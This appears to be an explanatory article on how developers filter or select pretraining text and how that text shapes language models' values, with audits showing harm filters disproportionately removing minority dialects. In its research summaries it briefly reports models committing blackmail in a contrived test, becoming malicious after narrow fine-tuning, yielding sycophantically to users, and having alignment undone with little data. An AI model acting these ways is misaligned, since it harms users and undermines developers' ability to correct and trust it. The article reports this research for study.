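# Filtering web scrapes or choosing sources first: how training data shapes a language model's values

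## What is the difference between filtering a scrape and choosing sources first?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large number of examples. The examples influence what the model can do and how it tends to behave, including which norms it follows when it talks to people. Most developers start with a scrape, a mass of pages that software has copied from the public web, and then remove the text they consider harmful or useless. A developer can instead choose sources before collecting any text. Some also write documents to teach particular behaviour, or have another model write them. Large developers combine these practices in proportions they seldom publish.

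### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a corpus that now runs to many trillions of tokens. Midtraining is a shorter final part of this process that uses higher-quality or more specialised text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example conversations, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for good results.

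Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes these stages for a current model whose parameters anyone can download. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. Midtraining concentrated on science, programming and command-line work, and extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to a million tokens. In post-training, the model attempted tasks more than 100 million times during four weeks of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Filters and source lists matter most for pretraining, because most of the web text is used at that stage.

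### From web page to training text

People on a support forum might advise a woman who wants to leave a violent partner. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages, would fetch that thread along with everything else it can reach. Many developers use crawls published by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. In *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on how developers assemble training text, Held puts the archive at roughly 100 trillion tokens and shows students a random sample, commenting that most of it is "garbage (or worse)".

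Extraction software then strips out the menus, adverts and page code and leaves the posts. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of extracting text while keeping the later filters and training recipe the same. Models trained on Common Crawl's own text files averaged 20.7 across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result. Models trained on text from a stricter extractor averaged 24.1.

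Deduplication removes copies, so a thread that three other sites have reprinted counts once. Reflection AI started with 245 billion pages, and removing exact duplicates alone left 97 billion documents.

The next step is a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles a reference set such as Wikipedia or textbooks. Developers usually start with simple rules about language, page length and repetition. Some also use a small language model trained on Wikipedia and discard pages that it predicts badly. The most common tool today is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples and then scores every page. The choice of filter can have a large effect on the trained model's ability. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filtering model. The best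 classifier learned to recognise good text from two collections of explanatory answers, one of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

A quality filter can easily discard the support thread because its spelling is informal, its sentences break off, and its subject is unpleasant. Reflection AI evidently worried about filtering out unpleasant subjects, since it deliberately included well-written documents on taboo subjects in the test set for its own quality classifier. General filtering rules also do badly on text with an unusual form. Reflection AI tested a widely used set of rules, at their standard settings, on the science, code and mathematics web pages it had decided to keep, and the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens.

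The harm filter screens for toxic, sexual, hateful or dangerous text. It may be a blocklist, which is a list of words or sites that trigger removal or review, or a classifier that produces a harm score. The forum thread is again at risk of removal because its posters quote threats and describe assaults, and a program that counts violent words can't distinguish a threat from an account of one.

Developers combine the text that survives filtering into a mixture, which determines how often the model trains on each kind of text. Reflection AI sorted its English web pages into twenty tiers of quality, kept the top nine, and repeated the best pages about twice. Beam's final mixture was 35% English web pages, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web pages in other languages, with a small remainder. Mixing is an easily overlooked choice about values. Doubling the weight of one source and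 halving another changes the corpus, just as deleting pages does.

The experiments of Li and colleagues, though now dated, give an idea of how much filtering removes. Their pool held every page in Common Crawl's archive from before 2023, about 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Simple rules cut it to 19.9% of the original documents, and deduplication cut it to 13.7%. The quality classifier then left 1.4%, or about 2.8 billion documents. Beam's web pipeline keeps a larger share but still removes most of the text. Excluding pages in other languages, it reduced 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. Most of these steps remove duplicates, clutter and poor writing. A harm filter in such a pipeline removes more text from a corpus that other criteria have already reduced by at least 90%.

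### Two selection rules

Filtering here means collecting text broadly and then removing documents, sentences or tokens that a rule or classifier flags. Source-first curation means deciding which sources belong in a corpus before collecting from them. The full term is useful because people in this field use "curation" alone to mean different things. Held uses it for mixing, and Reflection AI uses it for its entire filtering pipeline.

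Write *h(d)* for the harm score that a filter gives to a document *d*, *t* for a threshold that the developer sets, and *A* for a list of approved sources. The two rules are then:

- Filtering: keep *d* unless *h(d)* is at least *t*.
- Source-first curation: keep *d* only if the source of *d* is in *A*.

A filter keeps a page unless something about it raises the score, so pages that nobody has ever looked at are included by default. Source-first curation excludes those pages by default, however good they may be.

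Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages, 60 of them harmful. The filter flags 45 of the harmful pages, along with 20 harmless ones. The approved list covers sites with 200 pages in the crawl, one of which is harmful.

| | Filtering | Source-first curation |
|---|---|---|
| Pages kept | 935 | 200 |
| Harmful pages kept | 15 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Harmless pages lost | 20 of 940 | 741 of 940 |

The 15 harmful pages that pass the filter are ones its makers did not anticipate, such as an insult in slang newer than the classifier's examples or a racial theory in courteous academic prose. The 20 harmless pages it removes look harmful on the surface, as the support thread does. The filter wrongly flags about 2% of harmless text, which is called its false-positive rate. In a pool of 200 billion documents, nearly all of them harmless, the same rate would remove around four billion harmless documents.

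Source-first curation loses far more, and for a different reason. The 741 missing pages include ones from a local newspaper, a retired engineer's notes on bridges and the support forum. They are missing because the people who drew up the list had not heard of these sources or had no time to check them, not because anyone judged the pages to be bad. The single harmful page got in because curators approve a source as a whole, without necessarily reading everything in it. The page may come from an approved digital library whose nineteenth-century novels describe colonised peoples with contempt.

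Each method has a setting that trades one error for the other. Lowering the threshold *t* catches more harmful pages but loses more harmless ones. If developers lengthen the list *A*, they recover good text but have less time to examine each addition. If the crawl becomes ten times larger with the same proportions, the filter admits 150 harmful pages and keeps more than 9,000 good ones with no further work. The approved list yields nothing extra unless the approved sites have grown too, which largely explains why developers who wanted trillions of tokens turned to filters.

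### Where practice lies

The field began close to the source-first end. BERT, a 2018 Google model, was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3 billion tokens in total. Its makers didn't filter the text because they considered both sources good. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, about 10 billion tokens by Held's figures. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to pick the Common Crawl pages that looked most like the earlier, smaller collections.

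In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models and identified eight strategies that developers used to handle harmful text. The table orders them roughly from choosing sources to removing text.

| Strategy | How it selects text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Collects only from sources that researchers already trust | BERT, RoBERTa |
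| Human in the loop | People choose sites, or write and label text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Document seeding | Collects pages that meet a rule of thumb, such as upvoted links | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble a trusted collection | GPT-3, Gopher |
| URL blocklist | Drops pages from listed sites | Falcon |
| Rule-based | Drops text that contains listed words or patterns | T5, Falcon |
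| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as toxic | Qwen, OLMo |
| Safety policy | Follows the developer's own policy and judgement | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier concede that using authoritative sources is selection, not filtering, but they include it because it was the standard approach before researchers began to write about the ethics of language models. Several of the other strategies combine elements of both. A URL blocklist works on whole sources, as source-first curation does, but it keeps every site that nobody has listed. BLOOM's organisers instead applied source-first curation to the open web by crawling a list of domains that communities of language researchers had drawn up at hackathons.

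Quality-based selection combines the two approaches. It filters the whole crawl by a score, but the score measures how closely each page resembles a collection that somebody chose, so the preferences behind that collection shape the whole corpus. For GPT-3, that collection included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The developers trained a classifier to tell these texts from raw Common Crawl, then kept the raw pages that it classified as belonging to the collection. Quality in this sense is a poor measure of harmlessness, and in Stranisci and Hardmeier's own tests, quality filters left most toxic sentences in place.

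The "safety policy" row is the hardest to place because it describes who decides but not what they do. Google's report on Gemini refers to safety filtering in line with the company's policies. For Llama 3, Meta's team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later step, which is not strictly filtering. Some models also appear in more than one row, so assigning a whole model to one method would be misleading. GPT-3 combined seeding with a quality classifier, and Falcon combined word rules with a blocklist of sites.

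Added text, meaning documents that someone selects or writes for the behaviour or norms they teach, lies beyond the authoritative sources at the top of the table. In source-first curation, a developer judges whether an existing source is good enough. With added text, the developer starts with a lesson and then finds or produces a document that teaches it, such as a story in which an AI system admits an error it could have hidden. The developer is therefore not limited to what people have already published, but is also more directly responsible for the content, since every norm in such a document is there on purpose, or at least through the habits of the model that wrote it. A developer can also mix added text into a filtered scrape, without a source-first corpus. Machine-written training text doesn't count as added text if its purpose is to teach a skill, as with generated algebra exercises.

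### Knowledge and disposition

The effect of these methods depends on whether the developer wants to change a model's knowledge or its dispositions. Knowledge means specific facts or skills that a model can use, such as how a particular virus behaves. A disposition, which some papers call a "propensity", is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as insulting people or seeking power. A model can have either without the other. For example, it may recognise every common slur but never use one, which is what a forum's moderators would want.

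Specialised knowledge tends to be concentrated in recognisable sources. Most of what a model could learn about growing a rare virus comes from virology papers, laboratory manuals and discussions among specialists, so a filter has a definite topic to look for and a curator has definite sources to leave out. Contempt for other people is scattered across comment sections, novels and parliamentary debates, often a sentence at a time, and someone who quotes an insult to condemn it uses the same words as the person who first said it. Post-training also constantly shapes how a model behaves, but a model that has never encountered a technical procedure cannot recite it, however it has been trained to behave. Successfully filtering out knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the same method would remove a disposition, and vice versa.

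### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom tell which of these methods shaped a given commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier checked how much each model's report revealed about its filters and data, and they describe disclosure rising and then declining. The makers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in the corpus. In 2021, a paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of ever larger language models drew attention to the problem, and a number of developers then documented their filters and released their code or data. More recently, developers have mostly withheld both. The reports for ten models in the survey's taxonomy, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no strategy for harmful pretraining text. Other reports follow the standard documentation format but give only generalities. Google's report on Gemma, for instance, briefly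 mentions heuristics and classifiers without describing them.

Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute the decline to a shift towards dealing with harm in post-training. They name exceptions, notably Dolma, the open corpus used to train the OLMo models. Dolma's developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. The newest reports in the survey date from about 2024, but documents from 2026 follow much the same pattern.

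Reflection AI's report gives much more detail on filtering data for quality than for harm. On quality, it gives token counts before and after each step, the accuracy of competing classifiers and the results of trial runs. On harm, it has one paragraph with no figures, in which the company says it filtered out sexual and similar "not safe for work" material, scrubbed sensitive personal details, and intends to add detection tailored to individual harms. The report has several pages on safety in post-training.

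The largest developers publish less. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is reducing personal information. The card's overview attributes improvements in the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, partly to the composition of the pretraining data. OpenAI therefore appears to treat the corpus as a way to shape behaviour, but the overview does not describe what changed.

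The EU's AI Act has made somewhat more information public, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler, material from partners, text that OpenAI and its contractors commissioned from professionals, and synthetic data from earlier GPT models. Safety is among the stated purposes of the synthetic data, so some of it may be added text in the sense above. The company reports filtering for quality and safety. It says its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It also uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which websites to exclude. OpenAI thus combined broad crawling,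 negotiated sources, a form of blocklist and machine-written text in building GPT-6 Astra's corpus.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar blend of Common Crawl, data from the company's own crawler, licensed data, synthetic text and printed works. Its one sentence on illegal content lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods but doesn't specify what the classifiers look for. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the release from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic had not disclosed.

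The European form's question about removal concerns illegal content, which limits what it can show about values, because most of the text that might teach a model to sneer, flatter or manipulate is legal. Neither company's summary gives a harm filter's threshold, its false-positive rate or the share of text it removed, so an outsider cannot work out how much harmful text the filter missed or how much good text it removed.

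## How much of a model's values comes from its pretraining text?

If post-training determined a model's values regardless of its pretraining text, choosing that text carefully would do little to shape them. Researchers have found evidence for and against this. Some have changed a model's pretraining text, or compared that text with the model's opinions, and found a clear connection. Others have tracked models through post-training and found that their answers to political questions shifted within the first tenth of it. These researchers measure "values" fairly narrowly, as dispositions rather than knowledge, such as which side a model takes on immigration or how easily it gives in to a user who disagrees.

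### Political leanings in the text

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued pretraining GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on six corpora of similar size. The corpora were news articles and Reddit posts, each divided into left, centre and right. The researchers gave the models the political compass test, whose 62 statements yield a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points on the Reddit corpora and 0.64 on the news corpora, and longer training on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

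The leanings also affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa variants to detect hate speech, the one trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news variant scored 86.2 and the right-leaning Reddit variant 86.9. These gaps are small. The researchers had already used a classifier to remove hateful posts from all six corpora, so a harm filter would have let through the text that caused the gaps.

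Neither model was trained as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether such a shift persists after post-training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) come closer to current practice in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from the training data of three open models, including OLMo 3, whose makers publish the data for each stage. They used language models to label each document's political leaning and its stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. Around one pretraining document in twenty had a political leaning, and there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

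Ceron and colleagues also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice sites. Across the eight issues, the stances of OLMo 3's base model correlated with those in its pretraining corpus at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The first part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After this stage, the model's stances correlated with those in the fine-tuning data at 0.96. Eight issues are few data points, and the text at every stage leaned the same way, so the correlations cannot show how much each stage contributed to the finished model. But the base model's leaning must come from pretraining or midtraining.

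The same study suggests that ordinary filtering may not change a model's politics much. The four pretraining and midtraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, although their makers had filtered them in different ways. Their political leanings differed in strength on some issues, but not in direction on any.

A model's leaning might still come more from post-training data than from the web. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. That is weak evidence against a link, because one post-training dataset had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the other for only 10.

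### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that pretraining also limits how long later changes last. They call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour "elasticity". Let *θ*₀ be a model before alignment training and *θ*₁ the model after training on an alignment dataset *D*ₐ. The model is elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset much smaller than *D*ₐ, turns *θ*₁ into a model *θ*₀′ for which

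*ρ*(*θ*₀′, *θ*₀) ≤ *ε*

Here *ρ* measures how differently two models behave, and *ε* is a small constant. This means undoing the alignment takes far less data than producing it did.

Their explanation treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't fit all its training data perfectly, and it achieves the best overall compression by favouring the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues derive that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

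|*D*ᵢ| × Δ*D*ᴋʟ(*i*) ≈ constant

|*D*ᵢ| is the size of dataset *i*, and Δ*D*ᴋʟ(*i*) is the change in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end: the same pull stretches the weaker one further. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast.

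The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. But developers train on one dataset after another, which gives recent examples more influence than their number suggests. The derivation also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation. The case for elasticity therefore depends heavily on their two experiments.

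The first tested whether models resist alignment. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each part. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. The second kind of training produced a lower training loss, meaning less prediction error, in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, but one was only 0.2320 against 0.2327. This is only indirect evidence of a pull towards pretraining text, because all the checkpoints had already been through some fine-tuning and an early checkpoint's answers may simply be easier to predict.

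The second experiment tested whether aligned models rebound towards their pretraining behaviour. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline later levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. However, negative examples teach negative behaviour whether or not the model tends to rebound. A comparison of TinyLlama checkpoints is more informative. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens deteriorated faster at first than the one pretrained on 2 trillion, but a model with more pretraining may learn faster from any new examples.

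*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory of elasticity to individual examples. It proposes that a model reverts most when the new examples differ sharply from what it would have written. If the theory is right, pretraining text matters most after release, when customers fine-tune the model.

### Values during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed evidence for the opposing view, that a model's values come mainly from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o rated each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots,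 its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, its probability of giving a neutral answer barely changed, and its probability of giving a supportive one rose by 0.15.

The datasets themselves differed in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

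Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. They describe the effect on values as minimal, though in their results support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. The answers in a standard pair usually take the same side and differ in tone or length. When the researchers wrote pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common algorithm, DPO, shifted the model's stances strongly, while another, PPO, left them almost unchanged. The usual small effect therefore depends partly on both the data and the algorithm.

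*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a test at much larger scale. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, opportunities to cheat on a programming task, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly, which surprised the team.

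*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* separates the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from those of reinforcement learning. It credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT" for the traits, though its title could be misread as crediting SFT alone. Bhatia and colleagues also began with finished base models and left the role of pretraining to future work. Neither study varied the pretraining text. A reader commenting on the Gemini post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case other developers could see a larger effect from theirs. The Gemini team also cautions against applying the finding to other model families.

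### How both can be true

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account in which both pretraining and post-training matter. A model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, because its text contains many kinds of writer and speaker. Post-training then draws out one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. In this account, pretraining determines which characters and norms a model can represent and how probable each is at the start, and post-training changes those probabilities.

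A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let *O*₀ be the odds that a base model answers as a candid character and not a flattering one. If each fine-tuning example fits the candid character *r* times better, the odds after *n* examples are

*O*ₙ = *O*₀ × *r*ⁿ

Suppose *r* is 2. If the candid character starts with a probability of 1%, ten examples raise it to about 91%. If it starts at one in a million, ten examples raise it to only 0.1%, and it takes twenty to reach about 50%. Examples that fit both characters equally well have an *r* of 1, so no number of them changes the pretraining odds. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the rule accounts for both rapid change in fine-tuning and a lasting influence of pretraining.

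Some evidence from inside models fits the account. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Adding such a vector while the model runs makes it show more of the trait. In OLMo 3, the vectors formed after about 0.22% of the training tokens, and vectors from early base-model checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes models that became malicious on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on bad advice in one narrow field. OpenAI had already found that this fine-tuning activated internal features related to misaligned characters, and that those features helped cause the malicious behaviour.

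*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) shows the division most directly. Huang and Cai measured sycophancy, the habit of yielding to a user who gives no new evidence, in 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. In one test, a user confesses to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

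Most model lineages already gave in before post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the extra probability of giving in rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after midtraining began, when its developers introduced instruction examples. In Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, it changed by a median of 0.11 between base model and release, rising in some and falling in others.

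Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a released model would yield on from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after preference training cut the remaining prediction error by 85%, while using a sibling model with the same base but different post-training cut it by 19%. In models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, using the base cut it by 15% at most. An average score can therefore stay much the same while the situations that trigger the behaviour change. The OLMo result also complicates the comparison, because developers now put assistant-style examples into midtraining.

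### Telling the two accounts apart

The most direct test would vary pretraining and post-training independently. Suppose a developer builds base models A and B in the same way, except that A's corpus favours economic growth and B's favours environmental protection. The developer then trains a copy of each on fine-tuning set 1, which favours growth, and another copy on set 2, which favours the environment. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of the four models' answers would favour growth under each account.

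| Model | Post-training settles it | Pretraining settles it | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, set 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A, set 2 | 20% | 80% | 55% |
| B, set 1 | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| B, set 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this question approximately with existing models. They swapped the fine-tuning sets of OLMo and T5, an older Google model, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models grouped more closely by base model than by fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well each model fits its group, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. But even the highest score indicates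 loose groups, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text. The study also measured reasoning biases, which are not quite values.

A second post from Google DeepMind's team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), found that pretraining's influence depends on the trait. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and varied only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still committed blackmail in a contrived test and still expressed doubt that the year was 2026. Neither behavior persisted with the answers from OLMo's own data, so both largely depended on the answers used. Expressions of distress when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong depended much less on the source of the answers. Gemini's base model also expressed more distress than OLMo's after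 training on the same data, which suggests that pretraining contributes to this trait. Because the three traits behaved differently, the team doubts that a single "Gemini" character explains them all.

The Alignment Pretraining experiment, covered in a later section, varied only the pretraining text about AI and found that part of the resulting difference between models remained after identical post-training. Another experiment is needed to test for elasticity, the pull back towards a model's pretrained behaviour. It would fine-tune two models on the same neutral data, choosing models that behave alike after post-training but have different bases. If each model drifts back towards its own base, the pull comes from pretraining, but if both drift the same way, the new data is more likely the cause.

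### From corpora to documents

Researchers do not yet appear to have traced any of a language model's values to particular pretraining documents. Ceron and colleagues found only correlations between values and whole corpora. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored individual examples of bad advice by their estimated contribution to broader misbehaviour, but in the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning. Retraining on the high-scoring examples raised the rate of misbehaviour, and retraining on the low-scoring ones lowered it. The most influential examples differed between models, though, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for their influence.

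Google DeepMind's team points to a more basic difficulty, which is that these methods usually estimate the effect of removing only a few examples. If any sufficiently large part of the data would produce a trait, removing a few examples has no effect. This is probably true of political leanings, since the documents that express them make up about 5% of a corpus and come from all over the web.

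## What do harm filters miss, and what do they wrongly remove?

If pretraining text helps form a model's dispositions, a harm filter can change them only through the text it leaves in. Audits of real filters have found that they remove a lot of harmless text, and that they often remove text by and about minorities at the highest rates. They also let through harmful text that uses ordinary words. Both errors result largely from how filters classify text.

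### How a filter decides

The simplest harm filter is a word blocklist. C4, the web corpus Google built for its T5 model, leaves out every page that contains even one entry from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. A support thread for a woman leaving a violent partner would be removed if one poster wrote the word "sex".

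A site blocklist matches addresses instead of words. The multilingual corpus OSCAR identifies adult pages with UT1, a list schools normally use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) puts the list's adult section at about 3.7 million records. Both people and software add entries, and the list includes some social networks because their users can post adult material. A harmless discussion on such a site would get the same label as pornography.

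Jigsaw's Perspective, one of the most widely used toxicity classifiers, was trained on online comments that people had labelled. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily more severe. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to filter C4. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of the corpus, a threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and a threshold of 0.05 left 22%. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher. If the scores are accurate, a document that scores 0.05 has a 95% chance of being non-toxic, and the strictest threshold removes mostly non-toxic text.

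A quality filter also produces a probability, but of something else. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, using 240 million words from chosen collections such as Wikipedia and the same amount of raw Common Crawl text. It computes

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

Each *x* reflects how often a word or short phrase occurs in the document, each *w* is a weight learned in training, and *b* is a constant. A weight is positive if its word or phrase is more typical of the chosen collections than of the raw crawl. The sum doesn't measure whether the document is true or harmful.

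### Why most flagged text can be harmless

Harmful documents are a small share of most web text, so even a fairly accurate filter can flag more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose 1% of 100,000 documents are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% (it flags 90% of the harmful documents) and a false-positive rate of 5%. It would flag 900 harmful documents and 4,950 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
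|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Kept | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

The filter flags 5.85% of the documents, and only about 15% of those are harmful. This last figure is the filter's precision. If *p* is the harmful share of the pool, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful documents and 5% of harmless ones. In a collection where 10% of documents are harmful, its precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) is about two-thirds. Where only 1% are harmful, its precision is about 15%, and the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% to raise that to half. A filter's precision in one collection is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another.

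The filter in the example still cuts the harmful share of the text from 1% to about 0.1%, and a developer with more text than it needs may accept the loss. OpenAI accepted a similar loss in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI set its filters to catch as many violent and sexual images as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke none of OpenAI's rules.

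Losing harmless documents does more damage when the losses are concentrated in certain kinds of text. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 15% of the harmless documents in one dialect, perhaps because its training examples contained little of that dialect. If 1% of the dialect's documents are harmful, the filter flags 15.75% of the dialect's documents, and only about 6% of those flagged are harmful. A dialect that made up 2% of the harmless text before filtering would make up about 1.8% afterwards. This change is small, but pipelines use several filters in a row, and three filters with these error rates, making their mistakes independently, would reduce the share to about 1.4%. The filters would also tend to remove the documents with the most distinctive vocabulary, so the remaining ones would not be representative of the dialect.

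### Early evidence on whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues were among the first to measure such losses, by comparing C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion), presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. They grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics.

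The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English, according to a dialect model trained on tweets. Some of the removed pages were pornographic or abusive, so these figures are not false-positive rates. In a small hand-checked sample of removed documents, only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The dialect model may also have misjudged web pages, which differ from tweets, but measurement error alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a nearly sevenfold gap between African American and White-aligned English.

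*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) explains why classifiers show a similar bias. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Xu and colleagues tested methods that reduce toxicity in a finished GPT-2 model, not pretraining filters. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

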